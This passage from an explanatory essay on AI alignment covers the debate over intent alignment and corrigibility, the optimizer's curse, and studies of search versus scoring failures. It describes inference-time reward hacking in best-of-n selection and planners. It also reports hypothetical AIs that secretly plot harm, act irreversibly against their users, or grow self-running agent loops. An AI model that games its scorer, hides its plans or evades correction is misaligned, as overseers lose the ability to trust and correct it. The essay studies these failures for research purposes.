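Dai's cases show how varied competence failures are. The wrong-folder agent missed a fact that was on its screen, and anyone who checked could have corrected it. A system that gives a persuasive but mistaken moral argument may be wrong about something that no human expert can settle either. Both systems could count as pursuing the right goal with false beliefs, but only the first error looks like an ordinary engineering problem.

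### Wrong about the user, or pursuing something else?

Kosoy, who had asked for a precise version of Hubinger's definitions, raised a different objection in a review of Christiano's essay. A well-intentioned mistake can be a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for the user. A skilled planner can still have false beliefs, and the more skilled it is, the more it can accomplish by acting on them.

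In Kosoy's deliberately extreme example, an AI called Alpha tries to serve its user but becomes convinced that it is inside a simulation controlled by Beta, a malicious superintelligence. Alpha takes an irreversible action that the user would approve of in the simulated world. But Alpha is in the real world, where the action serves Beta's values at the user's expense. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta influences Alpha only through Alpha's own reasoning about what Beta might do.

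Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but would find it surprising, especially if developers had trained Alpha to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it accepts correction and helps people stay in control. If Alpha could predict that the user would object and acted anyway, it would not be corrigible and would be hard to call intent aligned. Kosoy replied that Shah seemed to be conceding that intent alignment is insufficient and that corrigibility is a further requirement. Kosoy added that Alpha might not predict the objection, because its false belief about where it is also corrupts its prediction of what the user would say.

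Shah still saw no argument that the scenario was likely. Early advanced systems might not think about simulations, and it might be impossible to construct such a convincing hypothesis. A system that pursued the wrong goal seemed a more likely danger. Kosoy replied that an unlikely risk can still be urgent if the harm is great enough and a solution takes long enough to develop.

To defend working on the more tractable problem first, Shah described a bet on whether 21 tosses of a fair coin will produce more heads or more tails. Machine A is easy to build but misreports each toss with a probability of 1 percent. Machine B is perfect but has only an even chance of being finished in time. If the errors are independent, machine A identifies the majority correctly about 97 percent of the time. Relying on machine B gives 75 percent, because it is always right if finished, and otherwise the bettor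 has to guess. Machine A is clearly the better plan, but we can tell only because the example gives the error rates. Shah and Kosoy disagreed about the corresponding rate for AI, which is how often a well-motivated system would make a catastrophic mistake.

Kosoy also raised a less exotic case that is harder to place in the three-way division. A system that infers its user's wishes by inverse reinforcement learning may arrive at an entirely wrong reward function if it makes bad assumptions about human behavior. It could be described as trying to do what the user wants but being mistaken about what that is, or as optimizing something unrelated. Kosoy saw no clear line between the two, and argued that intent alignment depends partly on how someone interprets the algorithm. Shah said the system was not intent aligned, and more clearly not corrigible. Shah acknowledged the fuzziness but expected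 most cases to be fairly clear with full information.

Christiano had given Dai two clear cases in an earlier exchange. A system that commits "mindcrime" (harm to conscious beings that exist only inside a computation) because it does not notice the moral problem is aligned but has made a moral error. A system that plots to kill everyone is misaligned, since it keeps the plot secret because it knows people do not want it. This distinction depends on what the system knows, as does Google DeepMind's taxonomy, but it does not help classify a system that is sincerely and badly wrong about its user.

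Correcting an agent is a partial test of which fault it has. If the employee tells the old-files agent that old contracts matter, an agent that was trying to please the employee and had guessed wrong should now keep them. An agent that learned to delete old files for their own sake will probably go on deleting them unless it has some other reason to comply. The test can fail in cases like Kosoy's example, because a system that misinterprets human behavior may misinterpret the correction too. Researchers then couldn't tell from its response which fault it has, and would have to examine how it reached its conclusions.

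Kosoy proposed replacing the question about intent with a mathematical guarantee that, under stated assumptions, the system's expected loss stays below some limit. Shah objected that the guarantee would depend entirely on its assumptions. Kosoy answered that the proof would at least establish which assumptions were sufficient, and researchers could then judge from other evidence whether they were realistic. Such a guarantee could cover harm from both false beliefs and bad goals, so researchers would have less need to tell them apart.

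### A dangerous answer without a bad motive

The distinction between motivation and competence also becomes harder to apply when a system has several parts. Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person that can consult a superintelligent oracle, a system that only answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and working on the answer leads the oracle to pursue something harmful. Shah called the careless question a failure of competence, but said the combined system had no single motivation to assess. Christiano said the combined system was not aligned in situations where the person would ask such questions. On that view, alignment depends on the situation as well as the system, and one incompetent step can lead to a failure of motivation without any change to the weights.

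*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online essay, takes this further with a model that has no motives of its own. The model predicts text, has no memory between runs, and can do the equivalent of only about ten seconds of human thought in each run. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script. The script prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

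In the story, the user reads the script and does not run it, but the essay considers what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one run of the model might have detected that the runs were badly coordinated and written a program to pass information between them. Later runs could have added error handling and a shared database, until the collection of programs acted as a single agent pursuing paperclips. The model would be no smarter than before and would still have no desires. It wrote the script because training had made it good at finding effective answers, and this was one. Forbidding the model to call itself would not remove the danger, because it could recommend calling another model.

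The main objection in the comments was that the essay presents an intuition as an argument. The critic read it as claiming that agency is independent of optimization power, and considered this clearly false on any reasonable definition of either term. If a system must pursue goals to find extremely effective plans, then the powerful but goalless model in the story may be impossible.

This objection weakens the end of the story more than the beginning. Writing the first script takes modest skill, and developers now deliberately build similar loops around models. For that script to grow into a self-improving agent, a long series of events would have to happen, and the essay gives little reason to think they would.

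The story is also a weaker challenge to Christiano than it may appear, because the model has neither bad motives nor good ones. A system trying to do what the user wanted would have a reason to ask whether the user really wanted to run code that could do almost anything. The essay therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that removing bad motives does not make a capable system safe. It also does not establish which type of failure occurred. If the model's trainers would have rewarded the script even after seeing its effects, the specification was wrong. If the model would have rejected the script had it foreseen those effects, the failure lay in its beliefs at inference time.

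### Are AI mistakes like human mistakes?

In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, with Shah as first author, likewise ranked severe harm from mistakes well below severe harm from misuse or misalignment. "Severe" means that an incident significantly harms humanity. The researchers reason that a mistaken system is not trying to defeat its safeguards, so standard practices such as testing should work as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although the researchers acknowledge that this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe".

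The ranking covers less than it seems to, because the paper's category of mistakes is limited to short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm. That category may not include Kosoy's Alpha, which might carry out a long plan, or Dai's well-meaning systems, which might change people's values over many years. Alpha's case also involves an adversary, Beta, which exploits Alpha's beliefs.

The comparison with human mistakes is also uncertain. In a discussion of *Imagining and building wise machines*, a paper on how AI systems could monitor their own thinking, one reader wrote that people make many mistakes but catch many of the important ones, while language models do little of this checking by default. The reader expected that developers could add it to agents, so the difference may be temporary. Another reader noted that people often don't appreciate how unreliable human eyewitnesses are.

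Copying creates a difference between human and AI mistakes that may last longer. If three human reviewers each independently miss a certain fault 1 percent of the time, all three will miss it once in a million cases. Three copies of one model share weights and may share a blind spot, in which case all three could miss the fault nearly once in a hundred cases. The mistake is also likely to recur until someone changes the model or its surroundings. But a developer who finds the blind spot may be able to correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with human staff.

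*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* allows that running human-level abilities at much greater scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve. It warns that accelerating progress could leave very little time to notice problems and react. Testing and gradual release depend on having that time, so these assumptions also weaken the analogy that supports the judgment about mistakes.

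An aligned AI could mistakenly build an unaligned one, which could be much worse than deleting a folder. In a discussion of *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a participant suggested that the first AI with general human-level abilities might be a good engineer but a bad strategist, and warned that a smart but unwise superintelligence could build a still greater one. Christiano had included building an unaligned AI among the errors an aligned assistant could make, and Shah had named it as a way that a well-motivated system might still cause extinction. Because such a catastrophe would begin with a mistake and end with a system that has the wrong goal, anyone comparing the risk from mistakes with the risk from wrong goals would have to decide which to count it under.

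## How can a search fail when its goal is right?

A planner proposes candidate plans, predicts the result of each, scores those results and carries out the plan with the best score. The office agent does this loosely when it thinks of a few ways to free up space and picks one, while a robot's planner may do it explicitly for thousands of candidates. This comparison happens while the weights are fixed, so it is a natural place to look for inference-time failures.

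### Missing a good plan or misjudging it

A search failure occurs when a system would have scored a good plan above the one it chose, but never considered the good plan. Suppose the office agent could have freed enough space at no risk by compressing old logs, and would have rated this plan above all others. If it only considered ways to delete things, its search failed. A scoring failure occurs when the system scores a bad plan above a good one that it considered or could have considered.

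A plan's score can be wrong because the planner mispredicts the plan's result or because it misjudges that result's value. Let p(a) be the result that the planner predicts from plan a, r(a) the real result, and U the value the planner gives to results. The planner picks the candidate with the highest U(p(a)), but the people it works for care about r(a). The wrong-folder agent had a sound U but a wrong p, while the free-space and old-files agents had a sound p but a wrong U.

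The proposed third category can therefore include search failures, but only some scoring failures. If a bad plan wins because U is wrong, that points to a specification error or a learned-goal error. If it wins because p is wrong, the specification and the goal may both be right, and the failure can count as an inference-time failure.

Wrong predictions are especially dangerous to a planner because it chooses which predictions to act on. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for self-driving cars that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change after a given series of actions. Records of competent driving contain few crashes, so a world model trained on them predicts ordinary maneuvers well and unusual ones badly. To improve on the recorded driving, a planner has to consider unusual maneuvers, such as braking later than a competent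 driver would. The model will overestimate the value of some of these, and a planner that picks the maneuver with the highest predicted value tends to pick those.

### The optimizer's curse

This attraction to overrated plans appears even when the prediction errors for each plan average out to zero. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose each plan i has a true value v(i), and the planner has an unbiased estimate of it, e(i). Unbiased means that if the planner made the estimate many times, its errors would average zero. Let c be the plan with the highest estimate and b the plan that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that needs only two inequalities:

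e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no plan has a higher estimate than c. The estimates don't affect which plan is b, so b's error, on the far right, averages zero. The chosen plan's error, on the far left, is never smaller than b's, so its average is at least zero. That average is above zero whenever some other plan has a chance of getting a higher estimate than b.

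If three plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This rises to 1.54 with ten plans and about 2 with 30, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse weakens as the plans' true values get further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73 percent of the time. The 2006 paper put the average overestimate in this case at 0.22 standard deviations. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after a reader found an error in the simulation.

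A planner's tendency to choose plans it has overestimated is also weaker when its errors are shared across plans. Suppose two plans are equally good, and the planner is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the planner then chooses a plan it has overestimated. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen plan's estimate is right on average. For example, an office agent that misjudges the size of the whole disk may misjudge every plan by the same amount, which does not affect its choice.

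The same bias appears when people use one set of data both to make a decision and to judge how well it will work. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, relate it to overfitting, in which a model matches the quirks of its training data. One standard precaution is to judge the decision on data not used to make it, though this leaves less data to choose with.

An overrated plan can still be the best one available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the planner too optimistic about the result but need not make the decision bad. If the planner knows nothing else about the plans and all its estimates are equally noisy, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others, because a very noisy estimate is more likely to be the highest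 by luck.

### When more search makes the choice worse

A planner with the right goal and unbiased estimates can do worse the more plans it considers. Suppose 90 percent of the available plans are good ones worth 1, and the planner's errors in estimating their value have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 10 percent are disasters worth −5. They would take the planner into unfamiliar situations, so its errors in estimating their value have a standard deviation of 4. All the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. A plan picked at random is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average.

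If the planner compares ten plans, about nine will be good, and the best-looking of these will seem to be worth about 1.15. A bad plan will look better only if the planner overestimates it by at least 6.15. That is 1.54 standard deviations, which happens about 6.2 percent of the time. The chance that a given candidate is both bad and overestimated by this much is 0.1 × 0.062 = 0.0062, so the chance that the planner chooses a bad plan from the ten is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. A bad plan is worth 6 less than a good one, so the chosen plan is worth about 1 − 6 × 0.06 = 0.64 on average.

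With 100 candidates, the best-looking good plan seems to be worth only slightly more, about 1.25, and each bad plan still has a 5.9 percent chance of beating it. But there are now about ten bad plans instead of one, so the chance that one of them wins is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. The expected value of the choice falls to 1 − 6 × 0.45 = −1.7. With 1,000 candidates, a bad plan almost always wins.

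A little search does help here. The expected value peaks at about 0.9 with three candidates, because three plans almost always include a good one and rarely include a bad one with a large error in its favor.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what the planner would have expected before evaluating the plan, and to shrink noisy estimates more. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, a blogger who writes as titotal explains the formula for normally distributed values and errors. If m is the prior expectation, the revised estimate is

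αe + (1 − α)m, where α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the errors / standard deviation of the true values)²)

Suppose the planner knows how noisy each estimate is but does not know that the noisy plans are the bad ones. It can use the average of all plans, 0.4, as m for every plan. The true values have a standard deviation of 1.8, so α is 0.997 for the accurate estimates and 0.17 for the noisy ones. Among 100 candidates, a bad plan now needs an estimate of about 5.4 to win. The chance that any bad plan gets one is under 5 percent, and the expected value of the chosen plan is about 0.7.

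Shrinking prevents most of the decline, but with 1,000 candidates the expected value is still about −0.7, which is worse than picking at random, because the planner still assumes the noisy plans are no worse than the rest before it considers their estimates. If the planner has learned from experience that plans with such noisy estimates are always worth −5, then m is −5 and α is zero for those plans. It then ignores their estimates and chooses a good plan unless every candidate is bad.

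| Plans compared | Raw estimates | Shrunk toward the average of all plans | Shrunk toward the average of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | −1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | −5.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 |

The entries are the expected true value of the plan the planner chooses.

In this example the noisy plans are also the bad ones, but noise can lead to a bad choice even when the noisy options are as good on average as the others. In a simulation by titotal, 30 charities had true effects drawn from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the charities and 200 for the other half. The highest raw estimate belonged to a noisy charity 93 percent of the time, and choosing that charity was usually a mistake. Ignoring the noisy charities would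 have saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking the estimates, with α at 0.8 for the accurate group and 0.2 for the noisy one, gave a better average result than any other strategy.

Real planners rarely have the numbers that the formula needs. As titotal points out, nobody observes the true values directly, so it is hard to know how widely they vary or how large the errors are. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* worried that the correction relies on earlier estimates and could hide old mistakes. An AI planner's main difficulty is identifying which of its predictions are unreliable. The wrong-folder agent treated its current folder as certain, so it had no reason to shrink its estimate.

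### Scoring a known solution

When a real planner fails, its record usually does not show whether it missed a good plan or ranked a bad one first. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, developed a way to distinguish the two. They studied planners that control simulated robots and are given the goal as an image. A world model predicts what the camera would see after a series of actions, and the planner scores the series by the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, where a smaller distance is better. On some tasks, the search draws 300 action sequences, keeps the ten with the smallest distances, draws 300 more that are similar to those ten, and repeats this until it has evaluated 9,000 candidates.

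The test requires a known solution, a series of actions that reaches the goal. The researchers compute its cost with the planner's own world model and cost function. If that cost is lower than that of every candidate in the record, the failure is a search failure, since the planner would have chosen the solution if it had evaluated it. If at least one candidate has an equal or lower cost, they call the failure a scoring failure.

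The researchers first tested this on PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The goals came from segments of earlier demonstrations, so the demonstrated actions were known solutions. The planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks, and 17 of those were search failures. To check this, the researchers ran 900 of the planner's candidates for each task in the simulator. None of the 900 worked in the 17 search failures. In the other three, at least one candidate worked, but the planner ranked one that didn't work higher. On 96 further episodes, search failures accounted for 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another.

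Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, gave the opposite result. The planner failed 67 of 112 tasks with one world model and 85 with the other, and none of these was a search failure. In one case the model predicted that the chosen actions would open a door, but they left it half open.

A scoring failure could mean that the cost was a poor measure of success or that the predictions were wrong. To separate these explanations, Jia and colleagues also computed the cost from the image the robot actually reached. They measured how well the cost distinguished successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.94 on the real outcomes and 0.54 on the predicted ones, so the cost was a sound measure of success, but the world model's errors made it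 almost useless for choosing a plan.

The errors also fit the pattern expected from the optimizer's curse. Whenever the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed, its real cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The known solution has a real cost of zero, but the model predicted 0.58 for it and only 0.32 for the planner's choices. Many of the failures were modest, since full success required both the robot's hand and the object to end within 5 centimeters of their targets, and often only the hand missed. Still, as in the wrong-folder case, the system had a sound measure of what it should achieve but acted on a false prediction.

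### Searching harder, predicting worse

If this diagnosis is right, a bigger search should help on PushT and do little on Metaworld. When the planner used a world model called DINO-WM, quadrupling the number of candidates raised the number of PushT episodes it solved from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it solved 43 tasks instead of 45, even though the bigger search found a plan with a better predicted score in 108 of the 112 cases. The results were less clear with the other model, JEPA-WM. The planner solved two more PushT episodes and seven more Metaworld tasks, and the Metaworld gain was small enough to be chance.

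Jia and colleagues had also predicted that, when they enlarged the search, the rank correlation between changes in the predicted cost and changes in the real cost would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations for the two models were 0.51 and 0.24 on PushT and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld, all as predicted, though the difference between the environments was statistically clear only for DINO-WM.

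PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so a more telling experiment kept PushT, its goals and its search method fixed and made only the world model worse. The researchers did this by storing the part that makes predictions at lower numerical precision. On 32 development tasks, scoring failures rose from 22 percent of DINO-WM's failures at full precision to 80 percent at 6 bits and 100 percent at 3 bits. JEPA-WM showed the same shift, but only after a larger loss of precision. The type of failure therefore depended on prediction accuracy, with no change in the goal. Doubling the distance to the goal also increased the share of scoring failures, from 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures to 13 of 25.

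They also tested whether good plans were unavailable in Metaworld. For each of 168 new tasks, they retrieved the 30 segments of earlier demonstrations that best matched the robot's starting and goal positions. When the world model chose one of the 30, the robot solved 84 or 87 tasks, depending on the model. When the researchers averaged the 30 segments instead of using the model, the robot solved 127. Averaging also got the object to its target more often, so its advantage was not just in placing the hand. In 95 percent of the tasks, at least one of the 30 segments would have succeeded, so good plans were available, but the model often ranked a failing one first.

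A label of search failure means only that the planner would have chosen one particular solution over the candidates in its record. A larger search might still fail because it might find an overrated plan first. In a case labeled a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other good plans. The labels could change with a different known solution or a fuller record, although they mostly stayed the same when the researchers tried other successful plans. The evidence that search failures dominate comes from PushT and one other simple two-dimensional task, in which an agent has to find the door in a wall. All the experiments ran in simulation.

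The most important limit for the three-way division is that neither label establishes that the goal is right. Suppose an investigator tests the office agents with a safe plan that deletes only temporary files. The free-space agent scores wiping the shared drive higher than the safe plan, so its failure counts as a scoring failure. The wrong-folder agent's failure also counts as one if it rated its destructive command at least as highly as the safe plan. To tell the two apart, the investigator has to have each agent score the actual result, which only the wrong-folder agent would score low.

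### The empty translation

The known-solution test follows earlier work on machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes search errors, in which a system does not find the translation its model scores highest, from model errors, in which the model gives a higher score to a worse translation. The score is the probability the model assigns to the whole translation. A sentence has too many possible translations to try them all, so most systems used beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few best partial ones at each step. Beam search can miss the highest-scoring translation, so it was a plausible cause of bad translations.

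Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exhaustively. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation's probability can only fall as it grows. Once it drops below the probability of some complete translation, the search can safely discard the partial translation and all its continuations. This was too slow for practical use, but it let them find the model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences.

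For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the model's highest-scoring translation was empty. Ordinary beam search, which kept ten partial translations, missed the highest-scoring translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences. It was too weak to find the empty translations, so it never returned one, but it still found decent translations and scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Exact search made no search errors and scored 2.1.

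The model had a general bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the original sentence, many came out only a little longer than that. Dividing the score by the length of the translation, a common fix, brought the lengths back to normal. But on a subset of the sentences, exact search still scored slightly lower than plain beam search, at 36.4 against 37.0. When they instead gave exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. The model could rank translations of the right length quite well but failed badly at comparing translations of different lengths.

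The known-solution test takes less computation than exact search but reveals less. A planner's cost function may rate a known solution better than every candidate in the planner's record, yet rate something terrible better still. Exact search would expose this, as it did for the empty translations. A model's highest-scoring translation reveals little about how the model ranks the rest, so *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended exact search to several of the highest-scoring translations.

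A translation system could also have a faulty search and a faulty score at once. Beam search often missed the translation its model scored highest, and that translation was often worse than the one the search returned. An engineer who saw only the search errors and built a stronger search would have made the system much worse. Good behavior under a weak search is therefore poor evidence that a system's score or goal is right, because the search may be too weak to find the plans that would reveal a flaw.

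## Is exploiting a flawed score at inference time a specification error?

A stronger search would have made Stahlberg and Byrne's translation system worse without any change to its weights or its score. This kind of failure is the hardest to place among the three categories. The score is wrong, which suggests a specification error, but the harm appears only when someone strengthens the search in a finished system.

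### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n, a simple case, a language model writes n answers to the same request, a scorer rates them, and the system returns the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its ratings are a proxy for the true reward, meaning how good an answer really is.

Best-of-n can return only answers that the base model (the model without selection) might have given anyway, but it makes highly rated answers more common. Researchers measure the size of this change with the KL divergence. For each answer, they divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the base model and take the logarithm, then average the results over the answers that best-of-n returns. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero. It can never exceed

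log n − (n − 1)/n

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits this bound to Ahmad Beirami and colleagues. The derivation ranks the model's possible answers by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and assumes there are no ties. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that all n answers rank below u is uⁿ. The rank of the best answer therefore has a probability density of nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single random answer. For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, so log(nuⁿ⁻¹) averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

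With n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Drawing ten times as many answers raises it only to 4.08 nats. This slow growth can be misleading. Best-of-n makes any one answer at most n times as likely, so with n = 16, an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 tries appears at most 16 times in 10,000. But if the scorer rates that answer above all others, best-of-10,000 returns it 63 percent of the time, even though the bound is only about 8.2 nats.

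The divergence also limits how much selection can change the scorer's average error, but this limit soon becomes too loose to be useful as n grows. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the average can change by at most M√(d/2), where d is the divergence. This limit is 0.31M for n = 2 and 0.96M for n = 16, which is nearly the whole range.

An example from Wahi shows why the location of the errors matters. A model has five possible answers, and two scorers rate them differently.

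| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Scorer A overrates the two rarest answers, so the average first rises to 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.63 at n = 16 and 0.29 at n = 100, and ends near 0.10. Scorer B overrates the most common answer, and selection lowers the average immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2 and below 0.01 at n = 8.

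### When a better score means a worse answer

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define inference-time reward hacking for any selection method with a setting, such as n, that raises both the average score and the divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs when the average true reward is lower beyond some threshold than at it, even though the score and the divergence keep rising. For scorer A, the threshold is n = 8.

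They also state a theorem. For best-of-n and some similar methods, if the true reward is bounded, its average has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. That leaves four possible patterns:

- Monotonic improvement: the true reward never falls.
- Reward hacking: it rises, then falls.
- "Reward grokking": it falls, then rises.
- Immediate decline: it falls from the start.

The pattern depends on how true quality changes as the score rises. Increasing n shifts probability from answers below the e^(−1/n) quantile of the score to those above it. That quantile is the 37th percentile when n is 1 and the 94th when n is 16, so the outcome increasingly depends on the quality of the highest-rated answers. Hacking typically occurs when a higher score means better quality among low-rated answers but worse quality among the top ones.

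The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score have a true reward of 1, as do the top 0.1 percent, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and climbs to 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem holds if the true reward has at most one turning point as the score rises. Without that assumption, a developer cannot infer from a few small values of n how well a much larger search will perform.

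In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from an established one, which stood in for the true reward. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some of the small models, the true reward rose and then fell as n grew. When a model was always at odds with the true reward, it was best not to select at all. The researchers' remedy changes the search, either by limiting n or by picking among the n answers at random with an adjustable preference for high scores. In a test where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5 percent of answers, the second method beat plain best-of-n by about 10 percent once n reached roughly 50. Tuning it requires some measurements of the true reward.

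Their paper lists misspecification, goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as names that other researchers have used for reward hacking. Treating these terms as synonyms removes the distinction between specification errors and learned-goal errors. It also conflicts with Shah and colleagues' definition, which limits goal misgeneralization to cases where the specification is correct.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) provides direct evidence that the scorer matters more than the amount of search. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from tests of harmful behavior, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and chose the remaining answer with the highest reward score. A separate classifier judged 9.1 percent of the chosen answers unsafe when one answer per prompt was considered and 13.4 percent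 when all 256 were. With a different reward model but the same answers and filter, the unsafe share at 256 answers was 6.8 percent.

### Harder search, closed drawers

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies simulated robots that plan with a learned score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The planner starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behavior. At each step, it draws 256 variations on the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps, scores them, and averages them with more weight on the higher-scoring plans. It then carries out the first action of the averaged plan and plans again. A lower temperature makes the weights favor the top plans more strongly. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3 and hard search uses 0.01. In the main experiments, the planner used the simulator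 to predict the results of its actions, so the predictions were exact.

The scorer was a small neural network trained on pairs of short recordings, where a labeler had picked the better recording in each pair. Crowd workers labeled the recordings of two walking robots, the "cheetah" and the one-legged "hopper". For a robot arm, the labels came either from a program that made occasional mistakes or from Bakshi and Bose, who judged pairs of recordings shown in random order. The entries below are returns, the total true reward over an episode.

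| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Learned score, gentle search | Learned score, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

When the planner used the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on the hopper. With the learned score, hard search did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy in every row.

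The worst result came from the scorer with the highest accuracy on pairs of recordings held back from training. Scorers in the study picked the better recording in 75 to 97 percent of these pairs, and the one trained on a person's 300 drawer labels reached 97 percent. Hard search with that scorer lost 76 percent of the cloned policy's return. The drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy had opened it in 10 out of 10 and gentle search in 20 out of 20. In one recorded run, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

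The person's labels were nearly all correct, but the person could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It also did so when they dropped 55 pairs at random. It never opened the drawer when they instead dropped the 55 close pairs that the person could not judge. The planner apparently needed rankings for exactly those pairs.

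This makes the failure harder to classify. If the specification is the score, it is wrong, because it rates pulling at empty air higher than opening the drawer. If the specification is the set of human labels, it was adequate for what it covered, but the scorer learned a different ranking that fit the same labels. This resembles a learned-goal error, but in the scorer. The same fault can therefore be a learning error in one component and a specification error for the component that relies on it.

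The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem because they used recordings unlike the planner's candidates. The scorer trained on 500 drawer labels was correct on 88 percent of the held-back pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper's scorer had the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on individual steps in the recordings and 0.66 on the candidates.

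A proof in the paper gives a lower bound on a planner's true gain from selection. In the worst case, the true gain is σs less than the apparent gain, where σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidates and s measures how far the planner's weights depart from treating all candidates equally. For a planner that takes the best of N plans, s is √(N − 1), or about 16 for 256 plans. If the scores are normally distributed, the top one will typically be about three standard deviations above the average, so errors with only a fifth of the scores' spread are enough to cancel the guaranteed gain. In larger searches, even smaller errors are enough, because √(N − 1) grows faster than the top score does.

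Bakshi and Bose used this result to decide how hard to search. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by true return, checked how often the scorer ranked them the same way, and set the temperature accordingly. With the program's labels, this preserved 94 percent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86 percent on the plate. With the person's labels, the planner correctly did not search.

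The damage also occurred with inexact predictions and with a different way of choosing actions. On the drawer, hard search still did worse than gentle search when the planner used a learned model of the robot's movements, and when the scorer worked from camera images. In a separate best-of-n test with a scorer trained on 500 labels, picking the highest-scoring of 16 slightly varied actions was worse than taking one at random. With 2,000 labels, selection helped at every n. More labels also made hard search safe on the drawer but not on the plate, while on a window-opening task hard search helped regardless of the number of labels. Most of the results rest on 10 runs, and the human labels come from only two people.

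### The hopper falls with the right reward

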